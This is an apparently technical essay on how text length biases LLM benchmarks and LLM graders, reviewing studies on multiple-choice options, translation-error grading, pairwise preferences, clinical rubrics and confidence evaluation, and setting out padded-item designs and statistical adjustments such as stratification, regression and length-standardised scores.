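Zhao and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, and nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on text questions with the models of 2026. The nearest evidence comes from questions about images. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026), in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, asked models, including two reasoning models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to pick the description that matched a photograph. These are the percentages of correct answers for photographs of birds, with no species names in the options.

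| Model | All options long | All options short | Only the correct option short | Only the correct option long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 62.8 | 45.2 | 92.8 |
| o4-mini | 71.7 | 66.0 | 44.3 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 80.0 |

Atabuzzaman and colleagues measure how much a short correct option lowers scores by comparing them with the scores when all options are long. That comparison mixes length with information, because the short descriptions mention only two or three visible features. It is fairer to keep the correct option short and change only the length of the wrong ones. Lengthening the wrong options lowered GPT-4o's score by 17.7 points and o4-mini's by 21.7, despite its reasoning, but didn't lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's. In the same comparison with dog breeds, Claude's score did fall, by 11.7 points.

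Here GPT-4o and o4-mini still did worse when only the correct option was short, even though its length made it stand out. This points to a real preference for long options. The preference was weaker when the options included the species names. Without the names, GPT-4o scored 47.7 points higher when only the correct option was long than when only the correct option was short. With them, the gap was 15.5 points. This is consistent with the idea that length matters most when a model has little other information to use.

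### A property of the rule or of the model

An evaluator can check whether a length effect comes from the scoring rule by storing the log-probabilities and rescoring the options with another rule. If the preference for short options disappears, it came from the scoring rule rather than the model's knowledge, so changing the rule is a proper fix.

A model's preference for long options in the letter format would matter to someone who uses it to choose between proposals of different lengths, but it doesn't reflect the model's knowledge of medicine, law or whatever else the questions test. Rescoring is a poor fix here. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues applied PMI to Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the bird questions, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 46.5% where only the correct option was short, but fell from 93.4% to 74.5% where only the correct option was long. The average of the two barely changed, from 60.0%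 to 60.5%.

Changing the options is more promising, but it can overcorrect as well. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions with images, used GPT-5.4 to edit questions whose correct option was the longest. The model was told to make at least one wrong option longer if it could do so safely. If every question in a four-option test were edited this way, a model could rule out the longest option each time and raise its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%. A model that prefers long options would lose marks for this habit instead of gaining them, with no change in its medical knowledge.

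## Graders that respond to the length of the text they grade

When a language model grades free text, the tested model's answer becomes part of the grader's input. Length can then affect a score both when the tested model reads the item and when the grader reads the answer.

A grader may read long answers less carefully and overlook mistakes. It may also favor longer or shorter answers when quality is equal. *Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of software that estimates the quality of translations, defines length bias as the average score at a given length minus the true quality. But a long answer deserves a higher score if it contains more of what the grader was told to look for.

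### Translation errors missed in long texts

Professional evaluators often grade a translation by marking each error and its severity. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) gave this task to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human annotators had already marked the errors in the same translations, which covered three language pairs.

The two Amazon researchers presented the texts in three sizes: segments of one or a few sentences (averaging 103 tokens, source and translation together), whole documents (507 tokens) and random groups of five documents (2,713 tokens). Joining texts doesn't change how many errors they contain, so an ideal grader would find as many in a document as in its separate segments. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of length much better than a comparison of naturally short and long documents would.

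The models found far fewer errors in the longer texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list of errors for a document averaged about 300 tokens, while its lists for the segments of the same document added up to about 1,000. Domhan and Zhu suggest that models rarely encounter responses that long; in a large collection of chats, 99% of replies had fewer than 516 tokens.

A grader can miss errors and still rank translation systems correctly. If one system makes 10 errors per document and another makes 20, a grader that finds half of them reports 5 and 10, which keeps the order, but a grader that stops after eight errors reports 8 for both, which hides the difference. Domhan and Zhu measured how often the graders put two systems in the same order as the human annotators did. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, this accuracy fell as the texts got longer.

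Long documents can also look better translated than short ones if the grader misses a larger share of their errors. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) scores a document by adding up its errors, weighted by severity, and dividing by its length. Suppose a 500-token document has 10 minor errors and a 2,500-token document has 50, so both have 2 per 100 tokens. If the grader finds 8 in the short one and 20 in the long one, the measured rates are 1.6 and 0.8. Dividing by length adjusts for the extra opportunities for error in a longer text, but not for the errors the grader misses. The study therefore has its grader assess one sentence at a time, with the whole document provided as context.

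Domhan and Zhu had tested that method against several others. Showing the grader five worked examples of about the same length as the text barely raised the number of errors it found, and ranking accuracy still fell. Asking for an overall quality score as well didn't help. Grading sentence by sentence kept the number of errors found much steadier, especially for GPT-4o, and improved the overlap with human marks in long documents. However, it requires a separate request for every sentence and can't penalise a translation for omitting a whole sentence.

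Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 43,307 human-annotated examples of all three sizes also removed most of the length effect. The fine-tuned grader listed fewer errors in segments and single documents than the other methods, but it still ranked the systems well, so consistency across lengths may matter more for a ranking than finding every error.

Other graders can instead score long texts too low. The quality-estimation software in *Penalizing Length* gave translations lower scores the longer they were, even when their true quality was the same.

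### Preferences between longer and shorter answers

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models directly for a length preference, using 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long and supposedly no better. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the grader preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so the two negative values are compatible with no preference.

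Soumik also cut some answers short, so that the longer version was more complete. All five models preferred the complete version in at least 88% of these pairs. A grader that favours padding can therefore still detect missing content, and a preference for long answers in ordinary data could come from a bias towards padding or from the longer answers being more complete.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare pairs of summaries of 200 science articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, and the point-biserial correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was 0.25. After the researchers had the summarising models rewrite until nearly every summary was close to 10% of its article's length, the longer summary won 57% and the correlation was 0.16.

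The correlation fell by only about a third, although the average gap between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one. In this design, *r*_pb is roughly that gap divided by the standard deviation of the length differences. The standard deviation must therefore have fallen from about 54 words to about 6, and the association per word became roughly five times as strong. It seems unlikely that each extra word affects graders' choices five times as much when two summaries are almost equally long. The remaining correlation may come from the content of those few words. Rewriting also changed what the summaries covered, so the drop from 74% to 57% doesn't measure a preference for length alone.

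### Completeness in examination answers

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found that longer answers to the same question scored higher, yet two models had almost the same average score even though one wrote more than twice as much as the other.

Lin took 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered them at low, medium and high reasoning effort, producing six answer sheets. The same six configurations then graded every sheet three times. For most questions, the graders had a rubric with the official answer, criteria with defined point levels, or both. To check the scale, Lin added an empty sheet, which scored zero every time, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 99.0% of full marks. Differences between the written answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in their scores, and differences between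 graders accounted for 0.2%.

Within a single question, the median rank correlation between answer length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for each of the six graders. This may not mean that the graders strongly prefer long answers. Claude's answers were about 520 characters long and averaged 0.875, while Luna's were about 230 characters long and averaged 0.868. Luna's average also rose from 0.790 at low effort to 0.934 at high effort, with little change in length.

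Lin attributes the link between length and score to completeness, since an answer that covers more of the rubric tends to be both longer and better. But one writer may need more characters than another to make the same point. If a wordy writer uses 2.3 times as many characters per point as a concise one, the wordy writer's answer covering two points of a four-point rubric will be longer than the concise writer's answer covering all four.

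| Points covered | Concise writer, characters | Wordy writer, characters | Score of either answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 280 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 180 | 420 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 240 | 560 | 1.00 |

The grader in this example counts only the points an answer covers. Both writers average 0.75, yet the rank correlation between length and score across the six answers is 0.48. This correlation depends on which answers the analyst groups together, as it does when two topics are pooled.

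The example's correlation of 0.48 is still lower than Lin's figures, and the empty sheet may be one reason. Lin left the two added sheets out of the agreement statistics but doesn't state whether the length correlations include them. The empty sheet is the shortest and has the lowest score, so adding it to the example raises the correlation to 0.68. Even if all six written answers earned full marks, so that their scores didn't vary with length, adding the empty sheet would give a correlation of 0.61. Completeness also doesn't easily explain Luna's improvement, since its best sheet was hardly longer than its worst.

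The nearly equal averages are better evidence against a length preference, but they don't rule one out. If Claude's answers were slightly worse and the graders gave a small bonus for length, the two effects could cancel out. Two model families are too few to separate these effects, and no human examiner marked the answers. Padding the existing answers and grading them again would be a more direct test.

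The rubric may keep these graders from rewarding length. On 12 questions, Lin removed parts of it and measured the share of score variance that reflected real differences between answers rather than disagreement between graders. This share was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 without the criteria and levels. When the official answer was removed too, the share was 0.628 and average scores rose by 0.074. Lin didn't repeat the length comparison without the rubric, so it is unclear whether the graders would have favored long answers.

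### Adjusting clinical scores for length

Longer answers scored higher in a clinical benchmark that uses rubrics. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 852 short clinical scenarios and 365 laboratory reports, all in Chinese. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each item, and the model gpt-oss-120b decided whether an answer met each one. An answer's score is the share of available points it earned, or zero if it contained a safety-critical error.

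To measure the effect of length, the team gave a third of these items to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max with three instructions, which asked for a concise but complete interpretation, an interpretation, or a detailed interpretation. The median answer grew from 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen, and scores rose as well. For each model and type of item, the team fitted a straight line through the three average scores. The four slopes ranged from 0.042 to 0.079 per 1,000 characters and averaged 0.058.

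They then used this average to adjust every answer from all ten models:

adjusted score = max(0, *S* − β(*L* − *L*₀)).

*S* is the original score, *L* is the answer's length in characters, and β is 0.0000575. *L*₀ is the median answer length, 1,151 characters for the scenarios and 1,730 for the laboratory reports. Answers with a safety-critical error stay at zero. The table shows how the adjustment affected five models on the scenarios.

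| Model | Mean answer length | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 2,181 | 0.453 | 0.407 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1,655 | 0.448 | 0.426 |
| Kimi-K3 | 933 | 0.442 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,291 | 0.378 | 0.376 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 749 | 0.374 | 0.398 |

Doubao fell from second place to fourth, and Kimi-K3 rose from fourth to second. The order on the laboratory reports didn't change.

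The adjustment may remove points that the longer answers deserved. The three instructions changed both length and content, so the measured slope combines any gain from padding with the average gain from the content that usually comes with extra length. The adjustment subtracts both. If the grader ignores padding, the adjustment penalises a model only for including more of the calculations, evidence and recommendations that physicians had asked for. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the slope reflects both length and content, and they present the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis.

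Some evidence suggests that many of the extra points reflected better content. The grader agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 judgements about whether an answer met a criterion, but the team didn't report this agreement by answer length. Researchers could measure λ by padding the concise answers with neutral text, and could find out how much the content had improved by having physicians grade the concise and detailed answers.

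The formula also rewards brevity itself. An empty answer would receive 0.066 on a scenario and 0.099 on a laboratory report, except on items where leaving out a required calculation or correction counts as a safety-critical error. By comparison, the weakest model's unadjusted score on the laboratory reports was only 0.182.

Applying one slope to all ten models is risky too. In the published averages, the Spearman correlation between a model's answer length and its score is +0.41 on the scenarios and −0.32 on the laboratory reports. With ten models, neither is distinguishable from zero. As in Lin's study, a given model may score higher when it writes more, even though the models that write most don't reliably score highest.

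The effect may be about the same size in both studies. At 0.058 per 1,000 characters, the 290 extra characters in Claude's examination answers would produce a difference of 0.017, and the actual difference was 0.007. The match is worse if the effect depends on the ratio of lengths, because the clinical results would then imply a difference of about 0.06.

### Grading accuracy on very long answers

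Research reports and surveys can be tens of thousands of tokens long. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgements of such texts with those of experts. They divided each of six datasets into quarters by length and measured the accuracy of four graders: Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6.

| Dataset and task | Mean length of graded text, tokens | Accuracy as length increased |
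|---|---|---|
| SurGE, ranking scientific surveys | 28,758 | Mostly fell |
| DeepResearch Bench, scoring research reports | 18,013 | Highest in the second quarter |
| RealDeepResearch, scoring formatted research reports | 10,131 | Mostly fell |
| MA, comparing medical reviews | 4,764 | No consistent direction |
| WritingPreferenceBench, comparing creative writing | 3,509 | No fall; rose for some graders |
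| VerifyBench, checking the final answer of a long analysis | 3,053 | Mostly fell |

The number of tokens alone doesn't predict whether accuracy rises or falls as texts get longer. Accuracy fell in VerifyBench, which has the shortest texts on average, but didn't fall steadily in DeepResearch Bench, where texts are about six times as long. The task probably matters more. A final answer may be harder to check after a long analysis, while a longer story may give the grader more evidence about its style.

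These trends may not be caused by length, because long reports also differ from short ones in topic and quality. Some are also based on few cases. SurGE has 82 instances, so each quarter has about 20, and an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Agreement among the four graders adds limited support because they judged the same texts.

A grader could also be less accurate on long texts without preferring them, if it made more random mistakes as length grew. But in one of the paper's cases, the grader seems to have given undeserved credit for length. A user had asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose molecules might point in different directions. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on the problem of direction. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The researchers picked this case to illustrate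 a failure, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

### When confidence and correctness share a length bias

Researchers also use graders to test measures of a model's confidence, which should be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The usual statistic, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless measure and 1 for a perfect one.

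To calculate AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are correct, and they usually rely on an automatic measure of correctness. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) that errors in this measure distort AUROC in different ways depending on whether they are related to confidence.

Let *a* be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and *b* the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the mistakes are unrelated to confidence once we know whether an answer is truly correct, the proof's result simplifies to

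measured AUROC = ½ + (*a* + *b* − 1)(true AUROC − ½).

When *a* and *b* are both 0.9, true values of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. All confidence measures move towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so their order stays the same as long as *a* + *b* is greater than 1.

That protection disappears if the correctness measure tends to make mistakes in favour of high-confidence answers. The measured AUROC is then too high, by an amount that depends on the confidence measure. Suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, half of each group are correct, and a correctness measure rejects every wrong answer but also 20 of the 50 correct long ones.

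| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Marked correct | 50 | 30 |
| Marked wrong | 50 | 70 |

In this example, length is unrelated to correctness, so a confidence measure based only on length, with shorter answers scored higher, has a true AUROC of 0.50. Its measured AUROC is 0.60. A useful measure that does not depend on length has a true AUROC of 0.60 but a measured AUROC of 0.58, so it ranks below the useless one.

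Common methods have this combination of biases. One confidence measure is the probability of the whole answer, which falls with each extra token, as it does for multiple-choice options. In experiments with four models and four question-answering datasets, its correlation with answer length was about −0.9. A popular correctness measure, the F1 version of ROUGE-L, compares the words of an answer with those of a reference. If the reference is "Paris" and the model correctly answers in a ten-word sentence, only a tenth of its words match, and the score is 0.18. Several earlier studies counted an answer as correct only if it scored above 0.5.

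Santilli and colleagues had four people judge each of 450 answers. ROUGE-L with the 0.5 threshold agreed with them no better than chance (a Cohen's κ of 0). A language model that compared each answer with the reference reached a κ of 0.80 to 0.85, about the same as the agreement between the human judges. Its judgments had almost no correlation with length.

The ranking of eight confidence methods changed with the choice of correctness measure. Counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive with real methods under the word-overlap measures but came last under the model-based ones. A classifier can also learn the length bias from its training labels. Confidence scores from a classifier trained to predict ROUGE-L's labels had a correlation of −0.7 with length, while scores from one trained on a language model's labels had a correlation of about zero.

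These answers were single sentences with a known reference, so the result doesn't conflict with the length effects found in summaries and long documents. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using the same language model to produce the confidence scores and grade the answers, because its grading mistakes could then correlate with its confidence scores.

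## Building and reporting a benchmark that controls for length

A team building a benchmark can write each problem at several lengths, which separates length from difficulty before any model runs. This isn't possible for some natural items, such as patient records and contracts, so the team has to rely on its choice of items and on statistical adjustment. Both methods need assumptions that the team can't fully check with the data.

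### One problem at four lengths

Suppose a team has 150 short reasoning problems, 30 on each of five topics. Each problem is about 250 tokens long and has some evidence, a question and one correct answer. The team adds filler to make versions of 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, which together with the originals gives 600 items. The evidence, question and answer stay the same word for word. Each version is four times as long as the previous one, so the lengths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

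In padding experiments, the drop in scores depended on the kind of filler and its position, so the design should vary both. The team could use two kinds of filler (text on the same subject and unrelated prose) and three positions (before the evidence, between the evidence and the question, and after the question). It would then apply each of the six combinations to 25 randomly chosen problems, five from each topic.

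A problem should keep the same combination of settings, such as where the filler goes, at every length. If the filler moved from the front to the middle between the 1,000-token and 4,000-token versions, the move could cause a drop in the score that looks like an effect of length. For the same reason, each longer version should contain all the filler of the shorter one plus more. The instructions and the grader should also stay the same, and the output limit has to leave enough room for an answer to the longest version.

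### Checking that the versions are equivalent

Filler can change a problem by accident. A passage about house prices might mention a second marble floor, or a date that contradicts the evidence. Reviewers should mark any sentence in the filler that bears on the answer and solve some of the long versions without seeing the answer key.

Reviewers only need to read the longest version of each problem, since it contains all the filler in the shorter ones. At 16,000 tokens each, or about 12,000 words, the longest versions of 150 problems add up to 1.8 million words, which would take one person 120 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If the team draws its filler from 15 shared texts, each used for ten problems, the reading falls to about 12 hours, plus the time to compare each text with its ten questions. However, one odd text would then affect ten problems.

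If reviewers find no faults in a random sample of 100 versions, the true share of faulty versions could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. If those faults always turned a right answer into a wrong one, they could produce a false length effect of up to 3 percentage points.

The team can also run a model on the filler and question without the evidence. If the model scores higher than it does with the question alone, the filler probably contains clues to the answer.

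### Why 600 items are not 600 independent ones

The analysis should compare each problem with itself. Let *s*ᵢ₁ to *s*ᵢ₄ be a model's pass rates on the four versions of problem *i*, from shortest to longest. The best-fitting slope per doubling of length is

*b*ᵢ = (−3*s*ᵢ₁ − *s*ᵢ₂ + *s*ᵢ₃ + 3*s*ᵢ₄)/20.

A problem with pass rates of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5 has a slope of −0.0875, a loss of almost 9 percentage points per doubling of length. The model's length slope is the mean of the 150 slopes, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √150. The team should also report the pass rate at each length, because a straight line would hide a loss that happens entirely at the first increase in length.

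Four versions of a problem share its difficulty, so their results tend to agree. Suppose the pass rate is about 70%, the model tries each item once, and results on any two versions of a problem correlate at 0.6. The design effect for the average score is then 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8, so the 600 items give about as much information as 214 independent ones. The standard error of the average is 3.1 points, compared with 1.9 if the items are treated as independent.

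The dependence between versions of a problem makes the length slope more precise, because their shared difficulty cancels out when we compare them. The standard error is 0.53 points per doubling of length, instead of the 0.84 that independent items would give. Matching this precision would take 1,500 unrelated items, and their slope would still mix the effect of length with that of difficulty.

Software that resamples the data to get a confidence interval should therefore draw whole problems, with all four versions and every model's answers.

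With one attempt per item, this design has an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 1.5 points per doubling, or about 9 points between the shortest and longest versions. It is weaker for comparing kinds of filler. Each kind appears with only 75 problems, so the two slopes would have to differ by about 3 points per doubling for the design to detect the difference as reliably. Giving every problem all six combinations would solve this, but would need 2,850 items.

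### Balancing topics and difficulty levels

With natural items, the simplest control is to choose them so that every topic and difficulty level has the same mix of lengths. Suppose a team has 400 algebra problems, of which 320 are short and 80 are long, and 400 geometry problems, of which 80 are short and 320 are long. A model that solves 80% of short problems and 50% of long ones in both topics would score 74% in algebra and 56% in geometry, a false gap of 18 points. If the team keeps 80 short and 80 long problems from each topic, the model scores 65% in both.

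Balancing leaves 480 of the 800 problems unused. It also assumes that the short geometry problems the team keeps are typical of geometry, which is doubtful if they are short because they are routine.

The difficulty levels need to come from something other than the tested models' results. If a team sorts items by how often those models fail them, long and short items at the same level will have similar pass rates even if length affects performance, because the levels already include that effect. Expert ratings avoid this problem, provided that the experts don't rate items as hard just because they are long.

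### Stratification and matching

Stratification keeps all the items and compares long with short ones only inside groups that are alike in topic and difficulty. The overall estimate is a weighted average of the differences,

Σ *w*ₛ(*p*_long,ₛ − *p*_short,ₛ),

where *p* is the pass rate in group *s* and the weights *w*ₛ add up to 1. It assumes that nothing else related to length affects the score within a group. Broad groups make this implausible, since "hard geometry" covers a wide range and its longest items may also be its hardest. Narrow groups run out of items. Ten topics, three difficulty levels and four length bands make 120 cells, so 600 items leave five per cell. A pass rate of 70% from five items has a standard error of about 20 points.

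Matching means pairing each long item with a short one that is similar in topic, difficulty and answer format. It doesn't need a formula for how difficulty affects scores, but it drops items without a partner, so the result applies only to the kinds of item that come in both lengths.

Errors in the difficulty ratings also leave part of the confounding in place. Suppose long items have a true average difficulty of 7 on a ten-point scale and short items 4, and 80% of the variance in ratings within each group reflects real differences. If a long item and a short item are both rated 5.5, the long one was probably underrated and the short one was probably overrated, because 5.5 is below the average for long items and above the average for short ones. Their expected true difficulties are 5.8 and 5.2, so matching on ratings has removed only 80% of the original three-point gap.

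Researchers can match the length of instructions as well as items. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two Reddit comments had changed the mind of the person it answered. Their method has a model analyse each comment for six persuasion strategies, such as distraction or attacks on someone's reputation, and then score it. These instructions are longer than a plain request to judge persuasiveness, so a better result could have come from the extra text. As a control, they wrote six general instructions that were at least as long as the strategy instructions but named no strategies, and averaged the resulting scores. The table gives the percentage of 807 pairs that each model judged correctly.

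| Model | Short general instructions | Long general instructions | Strategy instructions, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 57.5 | 60.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.2 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 60.0 | 60.6 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.1 | 58.4 | 61.8 |

Longer general instructions helped two models and hurt two, with an average change close to zero. The strategy instructions beat the general ones by 3 to 5 points for three models, but for Gemini 1.5 the advantage was a single pair. This makes it unlikely that instruction length alone explains the gains. The test doesn't control for the length of the comments, which could still influence a model's choice.

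### Partial correlation

If *x* is length, *y* the score and *z* a third variable such as difficulty, the partial correlation between length and score is

*r*_xy·z = (*r*_xy − *r*_xz*r*_yz)/√((1 − *r*_xz²)(1 − *r*_yz²)).

This is the correlation that remains after subtracting from length and score whatever a straight line on *z* predicts for each.

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) used partial correlation to separate two measures of word length. The models had to list English words made from seven given letters, as in the *New York Times* puzzle Spelling Bee, and found fewer of the longer words. A longer word has more letters to check and usually more tokens to write. Across 2,007 words, the number of letters and the number of tokens correlated at 0.466. The success rate had a partial correlation of −0.446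 with the number of letters, holding tokens constant, and −0.110 with the number of tokens, holding letters constant.

Solving the formula for the simple correlations gives about −0.53 for letters and −0.33 for tokens. Most of the apparent effect of tokens therefore came from their relation to letters. The token counts came from the Qwen tokenizer, and when only the Qwen models were included, the partial correlation with tokens was −0.004.

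An average close to zero can still hide differences. Tuck and Verma also compared words with the same number of letters. Success clearly fell as token count rose among six-letter words (a correlation of −0.213) and five-letter words (−0.139), but there was no clear correlation among words of four or seven letters. They attribute the decline to the work of checking each letter. However, the analysis controls only for token count, and longer words may also be rarer. The same method can be applied to input length, but the result doesn't carry over because it concerns the length of words that a model must produce.

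Partial correlation assumes linear relationships and an accurate measure of *z*. Like *r*_pb, it depends on the pass rate, so it is no better for comparing weak models with strong ones. It also becomes useless when length and the control are almost perfectly correlated, as token count and the number of reasoning operations were in MMLU, where holding one constant leaves only 3% of the variance in the other.

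### Logistic regression with topic, difficulty and item terms

Regression can handle several controls at once. For model *m* and item *i*, let *p*ᵢₘ be the chance of a correct answer in

ln(*p*ᵢₘ/(1 − *p*ᵢₘ)) = α_m + τ_topic + γ*D*ᵢ + β_m*L*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ.

α_m is the model's general level, τ_topic is a separate baseline for each topic, *D*ᵢ is rated difficulty and *L*ᵢ is the logarithm of length. β_m is the length slope on the log-odds scale. The item term *w*ᵢ stands for whatever else makes the item easy or hard for all the models.

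In the 600-item design, each problem appears at four lengths, so the regression can fit a free baseline for every problem and still estimate the effect of length. A natural item has only one length, so a free baseline for each item would completely absorb the average effect of length. For natural items, analysts therefore have to assume that the item term *w*ᵢ is unrelated to length. This assumption fails if long items are harder in ways that *D*ᵢ doesn't capture.

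The regression also assumes that each doubling of input length changes the log-odds by the same amount, whatever the starting length or topic. If a topic has only long items, its predicted score on short ones comes entirely from the slope in other topics.

To get an adjusted score, the analyst sets every item to the same length, computes the predicted chances and averages them. For example, if the slope is −0.2 per doubling, an item with a predicted chance of 80% at 1,000 tokens would have an 86% chance at 250 tokens.

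Controlling for length may remove little of a correlation, as Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Confidence*. They had 12 models answer items from 38 tasks and then rate, from 1 to 10, the effort each item took and their confidence in the answer, among other things. Higher effort ratings went with more wrong answers. Because these ratings could just reflect the length of the text, the researchers fitted a logistic regression for each model, controlling for prompt and answer length.

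On the easier set of tasks, after controlling for prompt length, a rise of one standard deviation in the effort rating multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.48. Controlling instead for two difficulty ratings by Claude Opus 4.7, one for language models and one for college graduates, gave a multiplier of 0.77. The effort rating overlapped far more with difficulty than with length. Prompt length was therefore a poor substitute for difficulty, and adjusting only for length can leave most of the confounding by difficulty in place.

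Neither regression has terms for the 38 tasks, so one task with long prompts and many failures can by itself create a relation between length and failure. A single language model rated difficulty, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that its ratings may not reflect true difficulty.

### When removing length removes ability

Suppose a benchmark has scheduling puzzles with three constraints, stated in 60 words, and puzzles with twelve constraints, stated in 240 words. Models C and D both solve 90% of the small puzzles. C solves 70% of the large ones and D solves 40%. If the benchmark has equal numbers of each, C scores 80% overall and D scores 65%.

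An analyst who gives each model its own length slope and adjusts the scores to 60 words will get 90% for both. The adjustment has removed the only difference between them, the ability to keep track of twelve constraints. The arithmetic is correct, but the long puzzles are long because they contain more work, and that work belongs to the test. (With one shared slope, both scores would rise by the same amount and the gap would stay at 15 points, so the adjustment would be harmless and also pointless for ranking the models.)

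The benchmark's makers can check whether an item's length is separable from the work it requires by trying to shorten it. If an editor can cut a 240-word puzzle to 120 words without losing a constraint, some of the length was only wording, and the makers can compare scores on the two versions to see whether that wording matters. If every cut removes a constraint, length and work are inseparable in that item, and it is better to report scores by number of constraints than to adjust for word count.

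Ratings of what each item demands can help with this decision. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate items from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and "volume". They class volume as extraneous, along with how unusual an item is and how hard its answer is to guess.

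Volume measures the time a fully competent person would need to read and complete the task, not the length of the text. Level 2 means 1 to 10 minutes, level 3 means 10 to 100 minutes, and level 4 goes up to about 16 hours. An olympiad problem about prime divisors, only a few lines long, received ratings of 3 and 4. Controlling for volume would therefore remove much of the effect of solving time as well as reading time, so it is more likely to overcorrect than controlling for tokens.

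Zhou and colleagues found that a classifier using only the three extraneous ratings could predict which items GPT-4o would get right with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.87 for the other 16 ratings. They conclude that benchmark makers should control these extraneous demands. But part of that 0.81 comes from working time and the number of answer options, so it is weak evidence about the effect of text length.

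The ratings are more useful for finding out why one set of items is harder than another. BIG-Bench Extra Hard uses longer inputs by design. Its ratings for volume and unusualness are high, while those for reasoning are mostly in the middle of the scale. Volume may account for much of a low score on this benchmark, so controlling for length would make sense if the aim is to measure reasoning. OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, has an easy and a hard part. The hard part has clearly higher ratings for reasoning and slightly higher ones for volume. One 14-billion-parameter model fell from 61.8% on the easy part to 13.3% on the hard part. Adjusting that drop for volume would remove some of the effect of the extra reasoning that the hard part was meant to require.

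### How the mix of lengths decides a ranking

Even if a benchmark's makers don't adjust scores for length, they influence how it ranks models when they decide how many long items to include. Suppose model A passes 80% of short items and 50% of long ones, and model B passes 70% and 62%. If a share *q* of the items is short, A scores 50 + 30*q* percent and B scores 62 + 8*q* percent.

| Share of short items | Model A | Model B |
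|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71.0 | 67.6 |
| 54.5% | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| 50% | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| 30% | 59.0 | 64.4 |

A scores higher than B whenever more than 54.5% of the items are short, so A is the better choice for someone who mostly has short questions and B for someone with long documents.

A length-standardised score makes the mix explicit. The ordinary score is Σ(*n*ₖ/*n*)*p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the pass rate in length band *k*, *n*ₖ is the number of items in that band and *n* is the total. The shares *n*ₖ/*n* often reflect nothing more than which items were easy to collect. Replacing them with chosen weights *w*ₖ that add up to 1 gives

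standardised score = Σ*w*ₖ*p*ₖ.

Standardising gives each item in band *k* a weight of *w*ₖ/*n*ₖ instead of 1/*n*. The standard error is √(Σ*w*ₖ²*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)/*n*ₖ), so it grows when a small band gets a large weight. With 140 short and 60 long items, model A's ordinary score of 71.0 has a standard error of 3.1 points. Standardised to equal shares, its score is 65.0 with a standard error of 3.6. With short items weighted at 30%, its score is 59.0 with a standard error of 4.6. The only way to recover the lost precision is to collect more long items.

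Standardising by length can also change the mix of topics. If the long items are mostly about law, giving them more weight also gives law more weight, so the bands should combine topic and length. Good performance at every length still raises a model's standardised score, whereas LongScore divides by the model's score on short text. Standardising also avoids overcorrection, because it changes the long items' share of the score but not their difficulty.

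The weight of each length band in the overall score should reflect the benchmark's intended use. For a hospital, the weights could match the lengths of the documents it handles. If the benchmark's makers don't know the use, they can publish the pass rate for each band and let readers apply their own weights.

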